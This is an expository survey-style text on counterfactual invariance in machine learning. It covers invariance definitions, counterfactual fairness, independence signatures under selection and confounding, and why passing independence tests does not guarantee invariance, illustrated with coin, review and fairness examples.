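The unaffected part can be hard to spot. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example in which Z, N_X and N_Y are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and

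X = 2Z + N_X,  Y = 1[X is even] + N_Y.

Changing Z from 0 to 1 adds 2 to X, and Y depends only on whether X is even or odd. Adding 2 doesn't change that, so Y is the same for both values of Z. The graph is Z → X → Y, yet Y is counterfactually invariant to Z. Here the groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}, and the part of X that Z doesn't affect is whether it is even. The graph alone therefore can't show that a variable fails to be invariant, unless it has a direct arrow from Z to that variable, which Fawkes and Evans prove is incompatible with invariance. If no path of arrows leads from Z to a variable, that variable is always invariant.

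This kind of invariance is fragile. Suppose that Z = 1 added 3 instead of 2 in one case in a hundred. Then 0 would be linked to 2 and 3, and 1 would be linked to 3 and 4. All five values would form a single group, so only constant functions of X would be invariant. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all variables are discrete, the causal models in which an invariant function can use any effect of Z have measure zero among all models, like a single point on a line. If Z affects every input variable, the unaffected part is almost always constant. A useful predictor that is exactly invariant therefore needs some component of the input, such as the topic, that Z does not affect. Approximate invariance is less demanding. In the altered example, changing Z would still leave "X is even" unchanged in 99% of cases.

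### Purely spurious associations

An invariant predictor may have to ignore useful information. Veitch and colleagues identify a case in which it does not. They call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z.

That is, once we know Z and the unaffected part, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label.

One example uses Amazon clothing reviews. Each review is assigned a random Z, and "xxxxx" is added to common words such as "the" when Z = 1, or "yyyyy" when Z = 0. The reviews are then resampled so that Z matches the label, a high or low score, in only 30% of cases. The part of each review that Z does not affect is its original wording. Anyone who knows that wording and Z can reconstruct the altered text exactly, so the altered text adds no further information about the score.

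The condition fails when X = 1 if Y and Z both equal 1, and X = 0 otherwise. Suppose X records only whether a film review contains the word "terrifying", and reviewers use this word exactly when they like a horror film. Among horror reviews, we can infer the verdict (Y) from the word, so X is informative even when we know the genre (Z). But the same reviewer would not have used the word about a comedy, so an invariant predictor must make the same prediction whether or not the word appears. If Y and Z are independent fair coins, predicting a positive verdict exactly when the word appears is right in 75% of cases. The best invariant predictor is a constant, which is right in 50%.

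### Invariance of each case or of the distribution

The definition applies to every case separately. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, consider this too fine-grained for their purposes and compare distributions instead. Writing Ŷ(z) for the prediction that would have occurred had Z been z, they require

P(Ŷ(z) | W = w) = P(Ŷ(z′) | W = w)

for all z, z′ and w, where W is a chosen set of observed variables. To calculate either side, one first uses the observation W = w to update the probabilities of the unobserved background variables, then sets Z to the chosen value, and finally works out the distribution of the prediction.

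Fawkes and Evans show how much weaker this can be. Let Z and U be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Ŷ = Z XOR U, which equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| U | Ŷ had Z been 0 | Ŷ had Z been 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the predictions are 1 whatever value we give Z, so the distribution never changes, yet changing Z reverses every prediction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, object to average criteria for this reason: a decision rule could strongly favour half of the people and strongly disadvantage the other half, and the average effect would be zero.

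Whether the two definitions differ depends on which variables W contains. If we also know that Z was 0 and the prediction was 1, then U must be 1, and changing Z would certainly have changed the prediction to 0. Fawkes and Evans prove that the distributional definition implies the strict one when W includes the outcome. Since the input X determines the prediction f(X), the two definitions are equivalent for a predictor when W includes all of X.

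### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues had proposed nearly the same requirement four years before Veitch and colleagues. Their Z is a protected attribute such as race, and a predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(z) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | X = x, Z = z)

for every x, y, z and z′. Because this conditions on the whole input, Fawkes and Evans conclude that it is equivalent to the definition of Veitch and colleagues.

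A fairness example from Kusner and colleagues shows why removing Z from the inputs is not enough. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so if the insurer ignores race and charges more for red cars, it will overcharge them. In a linear version, the preference for red is X = Z + U, where Z is race and U is aggressiveness. A regression on both X and Z can recover U = X − Z, which race does not affect, so using race makes the prediction fair. Two drivers of different races with the same X are not counterfactual versions of each other, because they differ in aggressiveness.

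Kusner and colleagues also measured how much accuracy was lost, using a survey of 21,790 American law students. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores, and assumed that race and sex affect both of these inputs. The root-mean-square error was 0.873 when race and sex were added as inputs and 0.894 when they were left out. It rose to 0.918 for a predictor that used only the part of the earlier grades and exam scores that race and sex did not explain. That predictor is counterfactually fair only if the assumed causal model is right.

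Fairness and selection bias are different reasons to require counterfactual invariance. With selection bias, the association between Y and Z may be an artefact of data collection. Kusner and colleagues require invariance for fairness, even when the protected attribute really affects the label, as when prejudiced employers make some borrowers more likely to default.

### Perturbation tests and sameness across domains

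A perturbation test samples pairs X(z) and X(z′), for example by swapping an actor's name, and compares the predictions. Veitch and colleagues could produce exact pairs for the added suffixes by swapping one suffix for the other. To vary the sentiment of ordinary reviews, they swapped positive and negative adjectives from fixed lists, which covers only some of the ways sentiment affects a text. A change in a predictor's output on an exact pair is evidence against invariance, but passing a limited set of tests does not establish invariance.

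Language models can produce more varied pairs, but they also change things they were not asked to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score language models' answers. Reber and colleagues added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only whether the first letter was a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the score of one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the result to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the two rewrites, which both contain the corrections. Across the reviews, the effect estimated this way was near zero, as expected, while comparing originals with first rewrites made an initial vowel appear to lower the score.

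The correction works if the side effects are the same in both directions and contribute to the score independently of the feature. But it estimates an average effect, and the XOR example shows that the average can be zero even when the score changes in every case.

Counterfactual invariance also differs from behaving the same way in several domains. In the coin example, a rule that follows Z predicts a positive label for half the cases in both domains, even though changing Z always reverses its prediction. A rule that follows the wording is counterfactually invariant, but in a domain where 80% of labels are positive, it would predict a positive label for 65% of cases instead of 50%.

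A domain label therefore cannot simply replace Z, although some training methods use domain labels for related purposes. Veitch and colleagues give the example of reviews from different websites, where Z might be the review score and the domain might be the website. There is no reason to expect that a review would be of the same quality if its author had written it for another site.

### Whether "had Z been different" has a definite meaning

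For the suffixes, it is clear what the text would have been had Z been different. This is less clear for sentiment or writing style, because they overlap with other features. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always occurs with positive emotion. The effect of optimism without positive emotion is hard to interpret, so the paper estimates the combined effect of optimism and whatever normally accompanies it.

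Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, instead define the effect of the feature alone by giving texts with and without it the same distribution of all other content. This makes the comparison precise, but the analyst has to summarise that content. A brief summary may omit something that matters, while a detailed one may almost determine whether the feature is present, which leaves few comparable texts.

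Another reply is to imagine changing the writer's instructions instead of the text. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, point out that one could tell people whether to write politely, so this intervention is well defined. To estimate its effect from existing texts, they must assume that readers perceive the politeness writers intended. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and use the rewriting instruction to make the intended change as specific as possible.

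Which predictors are invariant depends on the choice of intervention. Suppose changing a review's sentiment means that the reviewer disliked the shoes. The review might then have been shorter, so its length is not in the unaffected part of the input. If changing the sentiment means that someone replaced the adjectives, the length stays the same and an invariant predictor may use it. The three-part division of the input is therefore well defined only after the analyst specifies the intervention.

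The objection is stronger for social categories. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The usual causal graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department and assumes that one could change the mechanism behind either without affecting the other mechanism. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so one cannot separate them from it in this way.

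Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific changes, and note that experimenters already vary perceived race by randomising the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reply that people disagree about what race is and what it means to perceive it. They ask developers to state which view they adopt and which facts about a person they hold fixed. Name experiments give a definite meaning to changing the name on an application, but not to the applicant having lived as a member of another race.

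*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals to avoid separate interventions on social categories. In these counterfactuals, the causal laws stay the same, and Z differs because the background conditions differ. The resulting requirement differs from that of Veitch and colleagues, who define X(z) by setting Z directly.

Other authors keep the intervention and debate what should change with it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) considers a hiring experiment in which a male and a female actor both wear skirts and makeup. It argues that whether this isolates gender or removes part of it is partly a moral question about what counts as discrimination. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about comparisons that hold everything except race fixed. These comparisons are well defined even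 if race includes its social consequences, but in that case they measure only the effect of belonging to the category in name, so a researcher needs a reason for choosing them.

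## The independence that each causal structure implies

Nobody observes the same review under two values of Z, so an analyst can't check counterfactual invariance directly. But an invariant predictor depends only on X_Z^⊥, the part of the input that Z doesn't affect. If that part is independent of Z in the data, the prediction must be too. Veitch and colleagues use the blocking rules to find which independence holds under each causal structure, and they call it a signature of invariance. This independence involves only the prediction, Z and Y, so an analyst can test it on any labelled data set that also records Z.

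| Causal structure | Independence signature |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Causal, with confounding but no selection | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal, with selection but no confounding, and a purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

To prove this, one lists the paths between X_Z^⊥ and Z in each graph and checks which of them are open.

### Anti-causal data

When the label causes the input, as in the film example, three paths can connect X_Z^⊥ with Z:

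- X_Z^⊥ ← Y ← U → Z, if there is a confounder U
- X_Z^⊥ ← Y → S ← Z, if there is selection
- X_Z^⊥ ← Y → X_Y∧Z ← Z, through the part of the text that both rating and genre influence

The path through U is open, and so is the path through S, because the data are conditional on S = 1. But every path reaches X_Z^⊥ through an arrow from Y, so Y is never a collider, and conditioning on it blocks all three. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, whether the association between Y and Z comes from selection, confounding or both. For example, among film reviews with the same star rating, the predictions must have the same distribution for comedies and romances.

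This result holds even if the association is not purely spurious. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, mention heart conditions, which look very different in a child's electrocardiogram and an adult's. Disease and age interact in producing the signal, but conditioning on the disease still blocks the path through that interaction. The result does require that inclusion not depend on the unaffected part, X_Z^⊥. If a website drops reviews that lack general words of praise and also selects by genre, the path X_Z^⊥ → S ← Z is open, and conditioning on Y does not block it.

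### Causal data with confounding

When the input causes the label, the arrow between X_Z^⊥ and Y points the other way. In the product-review example, where Y is helpfulness votes and Z is sentiment, the paths are:

- X_Z^⊥ → Y ← U → Z
- X_Z^⊥ → Y ← X_Y∧Z ← Z

Y is a collider on both paths. Without selection, the data are not conditioned on Y or any of its effects, so both paths are blocked and f(X) ⊥ Z. Conditioning on Y would open them.

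A second coin example shows the difference. Let a and U be independent fair coins, let Z = U, and let Y copy either a or U with equal chance. Here a could record whether a review covers a useful topic, and U whether the product is a book. Books get positive reviews, and readers vote half the time by topic and half the time by product. Since a and U are independent, a = 1 in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Among helpful reviews, however,

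P(a = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 1) = 2/3 and P(a = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 0) = 1.

A helpful review must have received its votes because of its topic, unless it reviews a book, in which case the book may be the reason.

### Causal data with selection

Selection replaces the path through U with one through S:

- X_Z^⊥ → Y → S ← Z
- X_Z^⊥ → Y ← X_Y∧Z ← Z

Conditioning on Y blocks the path through S, where Y is a link in a chain, but opens the path through X_Y∧Z, where Y is a collider. The second path is open even without conditioning on Y, because selection conditions on S, which is an effect of Y.

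An invariant predictor can therefore fail both conditions. Suppose that topic a and sentiment Z are independent fair coins, that 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones are detailed, and that Y copies either the topic or the level of detail with equal chance. Among helpful reviews, a = 1 in 69% of the positive ones and 86% of the negative ones. Selection on Y and Z cannot change these figures, because they are already conditional on both variables. If the sample also keeps cases with Y = Z at a rate of 0.9 and all others at 0.1, as in domain A of the earlier coin example, a = 1 in 66% of positive reviews and 34% of negative ones overall. The topic depends on sentiment with or without conditioning on the votes, even though changing a review's sentiment would not change its topic.

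For this reason, Veitch and colleagues also assume that the association is purely spurious. If X_Y∧Z has no effect on Y, only the path through S remains, and conditioning on Y blocks it.

The formal definition of "purely spurious" is slightly too weak for this purpose. It also holds if every positive review is detailed and no negative one is, because the level of detail can then be determined from Z. But detail still affects the votes, so the path stays open. The verbal description of the premise in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) excludes this case by requiring that intervening on Z not affect Y and that intervening on Y not affect Z.

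### Selection and confounding together

The theorem does not cover causal data with both selection and confounding. Even if the association is purely spurious, the data are conditional on S, an effect of Y, which opens the path X_Z^⊥ → Y ← U → Z. Conditioning on Y also opens this path.

Suppose the website in the confounded coin example shows every helpful review but only a tenth of the others. This rule doesn't depend on sentiment, yet *a* = 1 in 65% of the positive reviews shown and 85% of the negative ones. Among helpful reviews, the percentages are still 67% and 100%, so a predictor based on *a* fails both conditions.

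Two special cases still imply an independence. If the analyst has recorded U and the association is otherwise purely spurious, conditioning on Y blocks the path through S and conditioning on U blocks the confounding path, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, U. If inclusion depends only on Z, then S is not an effect of Y, so the marginal condition f(X) ⊥ Z still holds.

### What the wrong condition does to a predictor

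In domain A of the first coin example, a equals Y in 75% of cases and Z equals Y in 90%, so a equals Z in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of cases. The table compares this domain with the confounded coins.

| Share of cases with a = 1 | Selected coins (domain A) | Confounded coins |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Z = 0 | 30% | 50% |
| Y = 1 and Z = 1 | 75% | 67% |
| Y = 1 and Z = 0 | 75% | 100% |

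The best invariant predictor follows a in both examples and is right in 75% of cases. It passes only the conditional test on the selected data and only the marginal test on the confounded data. The figures for domain A would be the same if a caused Y, which is why selection implies the same independence in both causal directions when the association is purely spurious.

Suppose we impose the marginal condition in domain A on a predictor that takes a and Z as inputs. Its outputs must then have the same distribution for both values of Z. When Z = 1, a is 1 in 70% of cases, and when Z = 0, a is 0 in 70% of cases. Unless the predictor is constant, it must therefore give (a, Z) = (1, 1) the same output as (0, 0), and (0, 1) the same output as (1, 0), so its output depends only on whether a equals Z. Such a classifier is right only half the time, and changing Z always reverses its prediction. The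 marginal condition is therefore wrong here, because it excludes the invariant predictor and allows one that is as sensitive to Z as possible, whereas the conditional test allows exactly the functions of a.

The conditional test is the wrong one for the confounded coins. When Y = 1 and Z = 0, the input is always (1, 0), so the predictor's output takes a single value. To pass the test, the predictor must give the same value when Y = 1 and Z = 1, where both (1, 1) and (0, 1) occur. The same reasoning for Y = 0 shows that (0, 0) must also get this value, so only constant predictors pass.

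An analyst who is unsure which condition applies can't play safe by imposing both. If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the average prediction for each value of Z is

E[f(X) | Z = z] = Σ_y E[f(X) | Y = y] P(Y = y | Z = z).

Makar and D'Amour use this equation to prove that, in their anti-causal setting, the best predictor whose error stays the same across domains always fails the marginal condition when Y and Z are dependent. In that case, the weights P(Y = y | Z = z) differ between values of Z, so the average prediction also differs if it depends on the label. The same argument applies to the whole distribution of f(X). If the label is binary and depends on Z, a predictor can satisfy both conditions only if its output is independent of the label, and such an output is useless for predicting the label.

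Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove more generally that no single independence condition suits every source of association between Y and Z. Besides selection and confounding, they consider labels that directly cause the spurious feature. For example, people asked to write contradictions for a data set of sentence pairs often used negation words. The path X_Z^⊥ → Y → Z is then a chain, so the conditional test is the right one, as it is under selection.

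### Demographic parity and equalised odds

The two signatures are also criteria of fairness between groups. If Z is a protected attribute, f(X) ⊥ Z is demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is equalised odds, which requires this only among people with the same true label. Since counterfactual fairness is counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute, the theorem shows which criterion a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as fundamental and derive the group criterion from the causal structure, but they leave open whether this is ethically sound.

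Equalised odds and demographic parity can require very different predictions. Makar and D'Amour trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with sex as the protected attribute. They sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women, and 90% of those without it were men. By Bayes' rule, 79% of the women in this sample had pneumonia, but only about 5% of the men. A perfect detector would therefore satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity, which requires flagging the same share of women and men.

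*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, a counterfactually fair admissions process at Berkeley would satisfy demographic parity. The overall gap between men's and women's admission rates would therefore be evidence against counterfactual fairness. This holds even though the gap arose from the choice of department, because counterfactual fairness also counts the effect of sex on that choice. Demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, however, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes a claim that the two criteria are equivalent.

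Anthis and Veitch extend the correspondence to two further structures, one of which is measurement error. Suppose race does not affect whether people commit crimes but does affect whether the police record those crimes. Race and the true label then both affect the recorded label, which makes it a collider on the path from X_Z^⊥ to race, so a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity.

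The other structure is selection on the inputs, as when a bank has data only on people who became customers because of their finances and a protected attribute. This opens the path X_Z^⊥ → S ← Z. Neither signature then holds, but calibration, Y ⊥ Z | f(X), can hold instead. It means that people with the same prediction have the same chance of a positive label in every group. A predictor that outputs the probability of a positive label given X_Z^⊥ is calibrated in this sense, but a cruder invariant predictor may not be. For example, conditioning on a constant predictor leaves Y and Z as dependent as they were.

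Anthis and Veitch illustrated these correspondences with the Adult data set, which records Americans' incomes and personal characteristics. They added a simulated protected attribute, introduced each kind of bias in turn, and built a predictor that is invariant if the association is purely spurious. The table gives the sizes of the gaps between the two groups, in percentage points.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
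|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the inputs | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, only the criterion that the causal structure implies has a gap near zero. Anthis and Veitch designed both the biases and the attribute, so the table confirms the derivation but does not show how often real data have these structures.

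### A general rule for other graphs

Fawkes and Evans derive a rule that gives the signatures for any causal graph. It uses valid adjustment sets, which researchers need when they estimate the effect of a treatment without an experiment. A set of variables W is valid for Z and the prediction Ŷ = f(X) if averaging over W gives the distribution that would result from setting Z to z:

P(Ŷ(z) = y) = Σ_w P(Ŷ = y | W = w, Z = z) P(W = w).

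Fawkes and Evans prove that every counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | W for every valid adjustment set W. The proof takes three steps:

1. Among cases with W = w and Z = z, the observed prediction is Ŷ(z), and invariance makes this equal to Ŷ(z′).
2. Because W is a valid adjustment set, Ŷ(z′) has the same distribution among cases with Z = z as among cases with Z = z′, given W = w.
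3. Among cases with Z = z′, Ŷ(z′) is the observed prediction.

The observed prediction therefore has the same distribution for z and z′ given W. Unlike the proof of Veitch and colleagues, this argument does not require Z to be discrete.

Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, explain how to find these sets from the graph. W must block every path from Z to f(X) except the directed paths, which follow the arrows from Z to f(X). W also cannot include any variable that comes after Z on a directed path, or any effect of such a variable.

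In confounded causal data, the empty set meets both requirements, which gives f(X) ⊥ Z. In anti-causal data with confounding, {Y} meets them, which gives f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. If the data include the confounder U, {U} also meets them and gives an additional signature, f(X) ⊥ Z | U.

Under selection, W has to include S, because the data are already conditional on it. The older back-door criterion excludes every effect of Z, so it would rule out S. The rule of Shpitser and colleagues allows S if Z affects it directly, but not if S is an effect of some part of the input that Z influences. In the causal direction, S is such an effect, through the path Z → X_Y∧Z → Y → S. The set {Y, S} is therefore valid only if X_Y∧Z does not affect Y, which is again the "purely spurious" premise.

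### When the unaffected part and Z share a cause

All three parts of the theorem assume that no other path connects X_Z^⊥ with Z. Veitch and colleagues call this restriction the main limitation of their work. In product reviews, for example, the product type may influence both topic and sentiment. Changing a review's sentiment would not change its topic, so a predictor based on the topic is invariant. But the path X_Z^⊥ ← product type → Z is open, and conditioning on Y does not block it.

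Suppose there are two equally common types of product, and topic and sentiment each match the type 90% of the time, independently of each other. Topic and sentiment then agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of reviews. Both tests would normally reject a predictor that follows the topic.

Veitch and colleagues describe their procedure as overly conservative in this situation because it discards more information than necessary. Worse, it can produce a predictor that depends on sentiment. As in domain A, every non-constant function of topic and sentiment that satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z responds to whether the two agree.

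If the analyst has recorded the shared cause, they can solve this problem by conditioning on it as well, following the adjustment-set rule. Kaur and colleagues do this when the shared cause is the domain itself, for example when one hospital treats more women than another and also takes its X-rays differently. In that case, only independence conditions that compare patients within the same hospital remain valid.

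Selection can also connect X_Z^⊥ with Z when they share no cause. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) discusses law school applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who still get grades good enough to apply are probably exceptional students. Among applicants, the disability is therefore associated with high ability, even if the two are unrelated in the population. A predictor that corrected for the disability would give these applicants higher scores on average, which violates demographic parity. Causal models that assume no such association would treat them as average applicants without the disability.

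### Telling selection from confounding

An analyst with anti-causal data doesn't need to know whether selection or confounding produced the association, because both imply the same independence condition. With causal data, the condition to impose depends on which one produced it, and the analyst can't tell that from the relationship between Y and Z alone.

Other features can help distinguish confounding from selection. If a feature influences the label but is unaffected by Z and shares no cause with Z, confounding alone leaves it independent of Z, while selection on Y and Z usually does not. In the coin example, confounding gives 50% in both groups, and selection gives 70% in one and 30% in the other. Independence is evidence against selection, but dependence is harder to interpret because an overlooked shared cause would also produce it.

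Kaur and colleagues propose a test for data from several domains. If Y is independent of the domain given Z, they infer selection. Otherwise, they infer that the label causes Z if the input is independent of the domain given Y and Z, and confounding if it is not. The test requires the domains to differ in how common each value of Z is, not in the rule for including cases, so it misclassifies the two domains of the first coin example. When Z = 1, 90% of labels are positive in domain A and 10% in domain B, which rules out selection by the test's first criterion. Because a has the same distribution in both domains given Y and Z, the second criterion then implies that the label causes Z. This mistake is harmless here, since both structures call for conditioning on Y. If the features that cause the label also vary between domains, Kaur and colleagues conclude that the structure cannot be determined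 from the data and that the analyst must supply it.

Kaur and colleagues consider this easier than drawing a full causal graph, because people often know how a data set came about. But their examples show the judgement can be difficult. In a set of satellite images labelled by land use, some regions are over-represented for certain labels because images from there were easier to collect. They class this as confounding, on the grounds that nobody chose the images by their label. Another analyst might call it selection, since ease of collection determined which images entered the data.

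Information about the wider population can reveal some kinds of selection. Fawkes and colleagues assume that sex at birth is as good as random in a whole country. They ask whether, among the people in the data, sex is still independent of the inputs they would have had as women or as men. If it is, the share of women with any given characteristics who enter the data cannot exceed women's overall inclusion rate divided by men's.

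For the Adult data set, this ratio is 0.475. Its compilers drew it from the 1994 US census using fixed rules, such as positive working hours and earnings of more than 100 dollars. They included every woman in the census who met the rules, an inclusion rate of 1, so selection must have made the potential inputs depend on sex. Fawkes and colleagues warn that data that pass this check may still be subject to selection, and data that fail it may be confounded as well as selected.

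## Why passing the independence test does not establish invariance

In the first coin example, the predictors that satisfied the correct independence condition were exactly the invariant ones, because changing Z altered every input in the same way. When cases respond to Z differently, their responses can cancel out in the data, so a predictor can satisfy the condition and still depend on Z.

Suppose a set of film reviews all have the same star rating, and a classifier judges a review negative exactly when it contains the word "slow". In one population of critics, half use the word in every review and half never use it. In another, half use it in every review of a romance and never for a comedy, and the other half do the reverse. If every critic is equally likely to review either genre, half of the reviews in each genre contain the word in both populations, so the prediction is independent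 of genre. But if a critic had reviewed the other genre instead, the prediction would never change in the first population and would always reverse in the second.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their signature is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and consider it the closest substitute available from observational data. They also point out that the data may lack some values of Z. If the training set contains no documentaries, testing on it cannot show how the classifier would respond to one. Fawkes and Evans examine how far from invariant a predictor can be when it passes the test.

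### The four response functions

The main example has a binary Z and a binary prediction Ŷ, with no confounding or selection. Each case has one prediction for Z = 0 and one for Z = 1, so it follows one of four response functions. Suppose independence holds, with P(Ŷ = 0 | Z) = p for both values of Z, and let λ be the share of cases in which the prediction is 0 for both values of Z.

| Response function | Ŷ had Z been 0 | Ŷ had Z been 1 | Share of cases |
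|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | λ |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 2p + λ |
| Copy Z | 0 | 1 | p − λ |
| Flip Z | 1 | 0 | p − λ |

When Z = 0, the predictions of 0 come from the "always 0" and "copy" cases, which together make up a share p. When Z = 1, they come from the "always 0" and "flip" cases, which must also make up p. "Copy" and "flip" are therefore equally common, and the remaining cases are "always 1". The data determine p but not λ, the share of "always 0" cases, because each case is observed under only one value of Z. Since no share can be negative, λ can be anything from max(0, 2p − 1) to p.

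A change of Z leaves the prediction the same in the first two rows, so

P(Ŷ(0) = Ŷ(1)) = 1 − 2p + 2λ.

The predictor is invariant only if λ = p. When p = 0.5, every value of λ from 0 to 1 fits the same data. The two populations of critics have λ = 0.5 and λ = 0, so a larger sample would not help to tell them apart.

The range is narrower for values of p other than 1/2, because the probability that a prediction stays the same when Z changes cannot fall below |1 − 2p|. If a classifier assigns the same label to 90% of inputs, changing Z can reverse at most 20% of its predictions.

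In anti-causal data, high accuracy similarly limits how sensitive a classifier can be to Z. Suppose that a binary classifier is wrong on 5% of reviews for each combination of verdict and genre, and that the verdict is a valid adjustment set under the blocking rules. Changing the genre does not change the verdict, so if it changes the prediction, the prediction must be wrong for one of the two genres. This can happen in at most 5% + 5% = 10% of cases. A classifier that is often wrong can be much more sensitive to Z and still pass the test.

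### The general results

Fawkes and Evans prove that independences alone put no limit on P(Ŷ(z) = Ŷ(z′)). In the binary example with p = 0.5, one can add any number of other variables, all independent of Z, of Ŷ and of each other. Every testable independence then holds, but this probability can still be anything from 0 to 1. Recording more variables and passing more tests therefore does not guarantee invariance.

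They also prove that, among discrete models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. In the binary example, each model that passes the test is a point (p, λ), and these points fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). The invariant models lie on the edge λ = p. An edge has no area, so a point drawn at random from the triangle has probability zero of landing on it. In larger models, invariance is still a polynomial equation in the model's parameters, which holds either everywhere or on a set of measure zero. The XOR example shows that it does not hold everywhere if the causal graph has a directed path from Z to Ŷ.

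The same kind of argument proves the earlier result that, in almost all discrete models, an invariant predictor uses no input that Z affects. Suppose f uses an input D that Z affects. Then, for some fixed values of the other inputs, changing D from one value to another changes the output of f. In a model where Z switches D between these two values, f is not invariant, so f can be invariant only on a set of models with measure zero. A discrete model has finitely many such functions, and the union of their sets still has measure zero. Fawkes and Evans see this as a problem for counterfactual fairness, since many researchers think race or sex affects almost everything recorded about a person, which would usually leave only constant predictors.

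Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, give a small model of this kind:

X = Z + 2U.

In one example, the input is X = Z + 2U, where Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability and U is independently −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Changing Z while holding U fixed moves X between −3 and −1, between −1 and 1, or between 1 and 3, depending on U. An invariant predictor must give the same output for both values in each pair, and because the pairs overlap, it must be constant across all four inputs. But a predictor that outputs 1 when X is −3 or 3, and 0 otherwise, passes the marginal independence test, because it outputs 1 with probability 0.4 for either value of Z. Changing Z would still reverse its output whenever U is not 0, which is 80% of the time.

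### Whether "measure zero" means "unlikely"

Fawkes and Evans compare their result with a standard defence of faithfulness, the assumption that data contain only the independences that the causal graph implies. Meek's *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (1995) proves that, for a given graph, the discrete distributions that violate faithfulness have measure zero.

Whether exact independence between Z and the prediction is evidence of invariance depends on how the independence arose. By Meek's theorem, if Z affects the prediction, the two are dependent in almost all models. So if nobody aimed for independence, an exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, and the better explanation is that Z has no effect, which would make the predictor invariant. But if a training method searched for a predictor that satisfies the condition, a cancellation is no coincidence,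 and the warning of Fawkes and Evans applies. The theorems don't contradict each other, because Meek considers all models with a given graph, while Fawkes and Evans consider only those that already satisfy the independences.

Andersen (2013), in *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters*, objects to treating "measure zero" as "rare". Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, but people use them constantly because they don't pick numbers at random. Evolution does not pick mechanisms at random either. Some sea slugs live in estuaries where the saltiness of the water varies widely, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the balance of ions steady. Slugs with badly matched pumps were less likely to survive. If the pumps compensate fully in each slug, its internal saltiness is invariant to that of the water, even though a causal path connects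 them.

Independence can also arise when invariance does not hold in every case. *When Dependence Disappears*, a philosophy paper on complex systems, describes predators whose effect on the growth of their prey changes sign between two phases. If the system spends equal time in each phase, the number of predators and the growth of the prey may look nearly independent, although the predators affect that growth in both phases. This is the "copy" and "flip" pattern again, and the paper argues that many systems produce it approximately without fine tuning.

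Natural selection favoured compensation within each slug, whereas the predators' effects cancel only on average. A training penalty for dependence is more like the predator example because it compares distributions of predictions, not two versions of the same case. Andersen's objection therefore shows that exact invariance can be common where something selects for it, but an independence penalty does not select for it directly.

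"Measure zero" also implies little about approximate invariance. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that near-violations of faithfulness can take up a substantial volume even with three variables. Similarly, in 19% of the triangle's area, changing Z would reverse at most 10% of predictions. That percentage is a probability only if p and λ are uniformly distributed, which they need not be, but many applications need only approximate invariance. For a stable error rate in new domains, the independence alone may be enough.

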